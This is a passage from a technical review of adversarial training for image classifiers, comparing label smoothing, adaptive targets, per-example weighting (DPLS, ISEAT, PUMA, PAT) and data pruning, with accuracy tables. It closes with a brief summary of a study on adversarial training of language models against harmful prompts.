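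Testing with PGD greatly exaggerates the benefit of DPLS on SVHN. With standard training, DPLS raised accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under Adaptive Auto Attack. Uniform smoothing produced a similar gap between the two attacks, so soft labels can make a network look much more robust under PGD than it really is.

The choice of difficulty measure matters less. With standard training on CIFAR-10, four measures gave between 52.73% and 54.03%, all above the baseline, and counting errors did best. Before DPLS, *CAT* (2020) had already set the smoothing separately for each image, based on how large a perturbation the image tolerates.

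### Targets that follow the network's predictions

Self-adaptive training replaces the fixed label with a running average of the network's own predictions. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, designed it mainly for datasets with wrong labels. Each image's target $t$ starts as the ordinary label. After a set number of epochs, training updates the target in every epoch and gives the image a weight $w$:

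$$t\leftarrow \alpha\,t+(1-\alpha)\,p(x),\qquad w=\max_k t_k .$$

With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.9, the target changes slowly. Suppose the clean predictions for image C stay at 0.20 for the true class and 0.60 for the strongest wrong one. After 12 epochs, the target gives the wrong class 0.431 and the true class 0.426, so training has started to favour the wrong class. Image C's weight has also fallen to 0.43, while guarded image A's weight is still 0.93.

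This is useful if the label is wrong. If the label is right but the image is unusual, the network learns to repeat its error. DPLS avoids this risk because it spreads the remaining probability over all the wrong classes and gives the true class the largest share, unless $\lambda$ is at its lower limit.

For adversarial training, Huang and colleagues used the adaptive targets in the clean term of the TRADES loss. They began updating the targets at epoch 70, five epochs before the first learning-rate cut. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was one to three points higher than with TRADES, and it fell much less late in training. An extended version of the paper, *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), reported gains in the same range under AutoAttack.

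Liu and colleagues found that on hard images, the network's predictions matched the adaptive targets much more often than the true labels, whereas on easy images the difference was small. This supports the idea that self-adaptive training works by letting the network avoid difficult labels. When Lee and colleagues compared remedies for robust overfitting over 200 epochs, self-adaptive training reached 52.94% accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack and DPLS reached 53.98%, against 51.80% for standard training. Averaging the network's parameters over training raised the DPLS figure to 55.91%, a gain nearly as large as that from DPLS itself.

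### Giving hard images less weight

GAIRAT gives the most weight to images that the attack defeats quickly. Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite, weighting each image in proportion to the probability of its true class under attack, $p_y(x')$. Images A, B and C therefore get raw weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05.

This rule does not simply favour the easiest images, because they have small gradients. If training treats the weight as a constant, an image's pull on its true-class logit is proportional to

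$$p_y(x')\big(1-p_y(x')\big),$$

which is largest at a probability of ½. Images A, B and C have values of 0.21, 0.16 and 0.05. A very safe image with a probability of 0.95 would pull no harder than image C. The weights thus shift training towards images of medium difficulty.

Liu and colleagues trained a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 38 epochs with ATTA, a fast training method that saves each image's perturbation and continues from it in the next epoch, so each attack needs only one step. In a separate version, they mixed the true label with a running average of the network's predictions on attacked images. They measured robustness with AutoAttack.

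| Method | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|
| ATTA | 44.48 |
| ATTA with lower weights for hard images | 46.15 |
| ATTA with adaptive targets | 51.17 |

Adaptive targets gained 6.7 points and weights only 1.7. The best competing fast method reached 51.12% but took more than four times as much computation. The ATTA baseline comes from RobustBench, so other differences in training may account for part of each gain, but the adaptive targets still have a large lead over the weights. One likely reason is that a low weight only slows the network's progress towards a fully confident prediction, while a soft target trains it towards a less confident one.

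### A weight for average-case robustness

A newer weighting method has a different aim. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, try to improve probabilistic robustness, the chance that a *random* perturbation leaves the prediction correct:

$$\mathrm{PR}=P_{x'\sim p_{\mathrm{dis}}}\big(h(x')=y\big).$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is a distribution centred on the clean image, such as Gaussian noise. A network can score 99% on this measure and still fail against an attacker who finds the remaining 1%, so the measure doesn't replace robust accuracy.

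Their method, PAT, samples damaging perturbations by combining gradient steps with noise. Within each batch, it weights each attacked image in proportion to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is the image's loss, which reduces the influence of extreme outliers. A large $\beta$ would leave almost all the weight on the easiest images, so they recommend a small one, such as 0.001.

At that value, the weight barely differs between examples. The attacked version of image C has a loss of 2.996 and gets only 0.3% less weight than image A. Even a loss of 20 would lower the weight by 2%. Such small differences seem unlikely to produce the reported gains. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-50-2, adding the weight raised probabilistic robustness at the largest noise level from 63.98% to 67.12%, but on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, adding it to ordinary PGD training lowered the same measure from 77.03% to 75.97%. Variation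 between runs could explain both changes.

PAT as a whole improves the measure it targets. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 80.62% at the largest noise level, against 77.03% for PGD training. But accuracy under PGD fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. The version without weights did equally badly under PGD, so the main cause must be the sampled perturbations rather than the weights. These results give no reason to use PAT against deliberate attacks, and they are weak evidence on whether hard examples harm robustness to such attacks.

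### Smoothing the most vulnerable images

Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, measure an image's vulnerability by how much the attack raises its loss, $L(x')-L(x)$. For images A, B and C, this is 0.25, 0.92 and 1.39. They found that during standard adversarial training, vulnerability rose for the most vulnerable tenth of the training images and fell for the least vulnerable. Training minimises the total loss, so it can do worse on some images if the gains on others are larger. Li and Spratling call this the robust shortcut.

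They then took a trained PreActResNet-18 and moved each training image steadily further along the direction found by a 50-step attack. About 20% of the images changed predicted class within the budget, and about 5% did so within a third of it. About half kept their predicted class at twice the budget, and around 14% kept it at some 30 times the budget, when a person could no longer recognise the picture.

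Li and Spratling describe these last images as excessively robust, but the attack may have failed on them. The attack lowered the loss on about 12% of the training images, which a perfect attack would never do because it could leave the image unchanged. Moving an image much further in an ineffective direction doesn't show that it is robust to other perturbations of the same size. The evidence that some images remain vulnerable is stronger, since a successful attack proves vulnerability.

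To test whether the unevenness matters, they fine-tuned the network for ten epochs with a penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. The penalty grew with the change in the network's logits under attack. Robust accuracy under the 50-step attack rose from 51.78% to 55.95%, and the share of training images whose loss rose by at least 1 under attack fell from 12.38% to 0.14%. They don't report results for the same penalty on a random tenth of each batch, which might also have helped.

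Their full method, instance-adaptive smoothness enhanced adversarial training (ISEAT), applies this kind of penalty to every image. It also perturbs the network's parameters, as AWP does. If $f$ gives the logits, $\theta$ is the parameters and $v$ is the perturbation of the parameters, the loss for one image is

$$\ell = L(\theta+v,x',y)+\lambda\,w\,\big\|f(x';\theta+v)-f(x;\theta)\big\|_2^2,\qquad w=1-\frac{r}{m}.$$

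The rank $r$ is 0 for the most vulnerable image in a batch of $m$. In a batch of three images, A, B and C, the weights are ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Training thus puts more weight on stable predictions for hard images, but the same weight on the correct label for every image. Ge and colleagues advise the opposite for hard images, putting less weight on stability.

ISEAT is among the strongest methods covered so far that use no extra data. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.42% to 56.54%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy at the last checkpoint rose from 12.27% to 20.17%, mostly because ISEAT nearly eliminated robust overfitting.

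Only a small part of this comes from treating images differently, as a fine-tuning experiment with the same network and dataset showed.

| Version | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.90 | 53.42 |
| Parameter perturbation only | 86.04 | 55.26 |
| Both, with equal weights | 85.15 | 56.20 |
| Both, with extra weight on the top tenth | 85.53 | 56.36 |
| Both, with ranked weights | 85.63 | 56.46 |

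Ranking the images raised robust accuracy by 0.26 points, about as much as the results vary between runs, and clean accuracy by 0.48 points. Ranked weights average about half of equal weights, so the penalty was weaker overall, which may explain the better clean accuracy. Because the difference is small, the conflict with Ge and colleagues matters less. If the penalty is well designed, it may not matter much which images get more of it.

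### Does the problem persist when data are plentiful?

A network that sees each image only a few times is unlikely to memorise it. Robust overfitting largely disappears when training includes enough generated images, so the harm from hard examples would probably shrink too.

Treating hard examples differently still helps when training uses a moderate amount of extra data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet already trained on CIFAR-10, which had 52.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, with additional images. After one epoch, ordinary adversarial training reached 54.11%, while a version with lower weights for hard images and a KL term reached 54.69%. After five epochs, the figures were 55.49% and 56.99%. The KL term could account for the whole advantage, because Liu and colleagues changed the weights and added the term at the same time.

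Two methods also helped when added to training with 500,000 unlabelled images. DPLS raised the accuracy of RST, which uses such images with the TRADES loss, from 57.26% to 57.81% under Adaptive Auto Attack. ISEAT reached 61.55% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for RST and 60.05% for RST with parameter perturbation. DPLS gives better evidence about individual images, but its gain of 0.55 points is half its gain on TRADES without extra data.

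Removal stops working when the training set includes a million generated images. In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 plus images generated by a diffusion model. Each epoch used 35,000 generated and 15,000 original images, so over 400 epochs the network was trained on each generated image about 14 times and each original about 120 times. They measured robustness with the CW attack.

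| Images removed | Clean (%) | CW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.87 | 58.57 |
| Random 22% | 87.64 | 58.27 |
| Hardest 12% | 86.05 | 58.40 |
| Easiest 22% | 88.87 | 57.40 |

Removing the hardest images lowered clean accuracy by almost two points and did not improve robustness. It helped during the first 100 to 150 epochs, before the network had seen many of the new images, but later it was worse than removing images at random. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the amount of data, since everything else stayed the same.

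A simple linear model suggests that the value of hard examples depends on how much training data there is. Maroto and Frossard trained a classifier to imitate another whose true boundary they knew. Examples near that boundary locate it most precisely, but a small training set contains too few of them, and the classifier overfits. With more data, they become valuable. In adversarial training, an attack can also push an example across the true boundary while its label stays the same. The example is then wrongly labelled, and more data doesn't correct the label.

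Their method, PUMA, therefore removes the easiest images and weakens the attack on those closest to the network's boundary. Clean accuracy rose from 87.87% to 91.37%, while accuracy under the CW attack stayed almost the same, at 58.53%. Weaker attacks on vulnerable images thus still seem useful when data is plentiful, and again they improve clean accuracy. An AutoAttack result would strengthen the claim about robustness.

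In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) pruned training sets with up to two million generated images. They scored each image by how much its true-class probability fluctuated during training, and estimated the scores of new images from those of similar ones. Removing a quarter of the original CIFAR-10 set by score left 52.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.58% for removing a random quarter. But when they cut the two million generated images to one million, keeping the classes balanced made more difference than choosing particular images. Random choice gave 63.13%, choice by score 62.29%, and choice by score within each class 63.56%.

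Research on larger datasets is mostly about other questions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work where robustness on CIFAR-10 rose with the size of the network and the dataset, with a predicted ceiling near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. Low-quality generated images limited the gains. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by also training with a diffusion model's internal representations. Neither result shows whether misclassified, boundary or high-loss images have unequal influence. No one appears to have left such groups clean, removed them or softened their labels in full ImageNet training, or with the very large networks and hundreds of millions of images used for the best CIFAR-10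 results.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) compared two sets of generated prompts designed to draw harmful answers from language models. Training on the 16 most effective prompts for each harmful behaviour gave 78% robustness, while training on the 16 least effective gave 39%. Training on just one effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%. The choice of examples can therefore matter more than their number, but the experiment compared strong attacks with weak ones and didn't test whether the model memorises hard examples.
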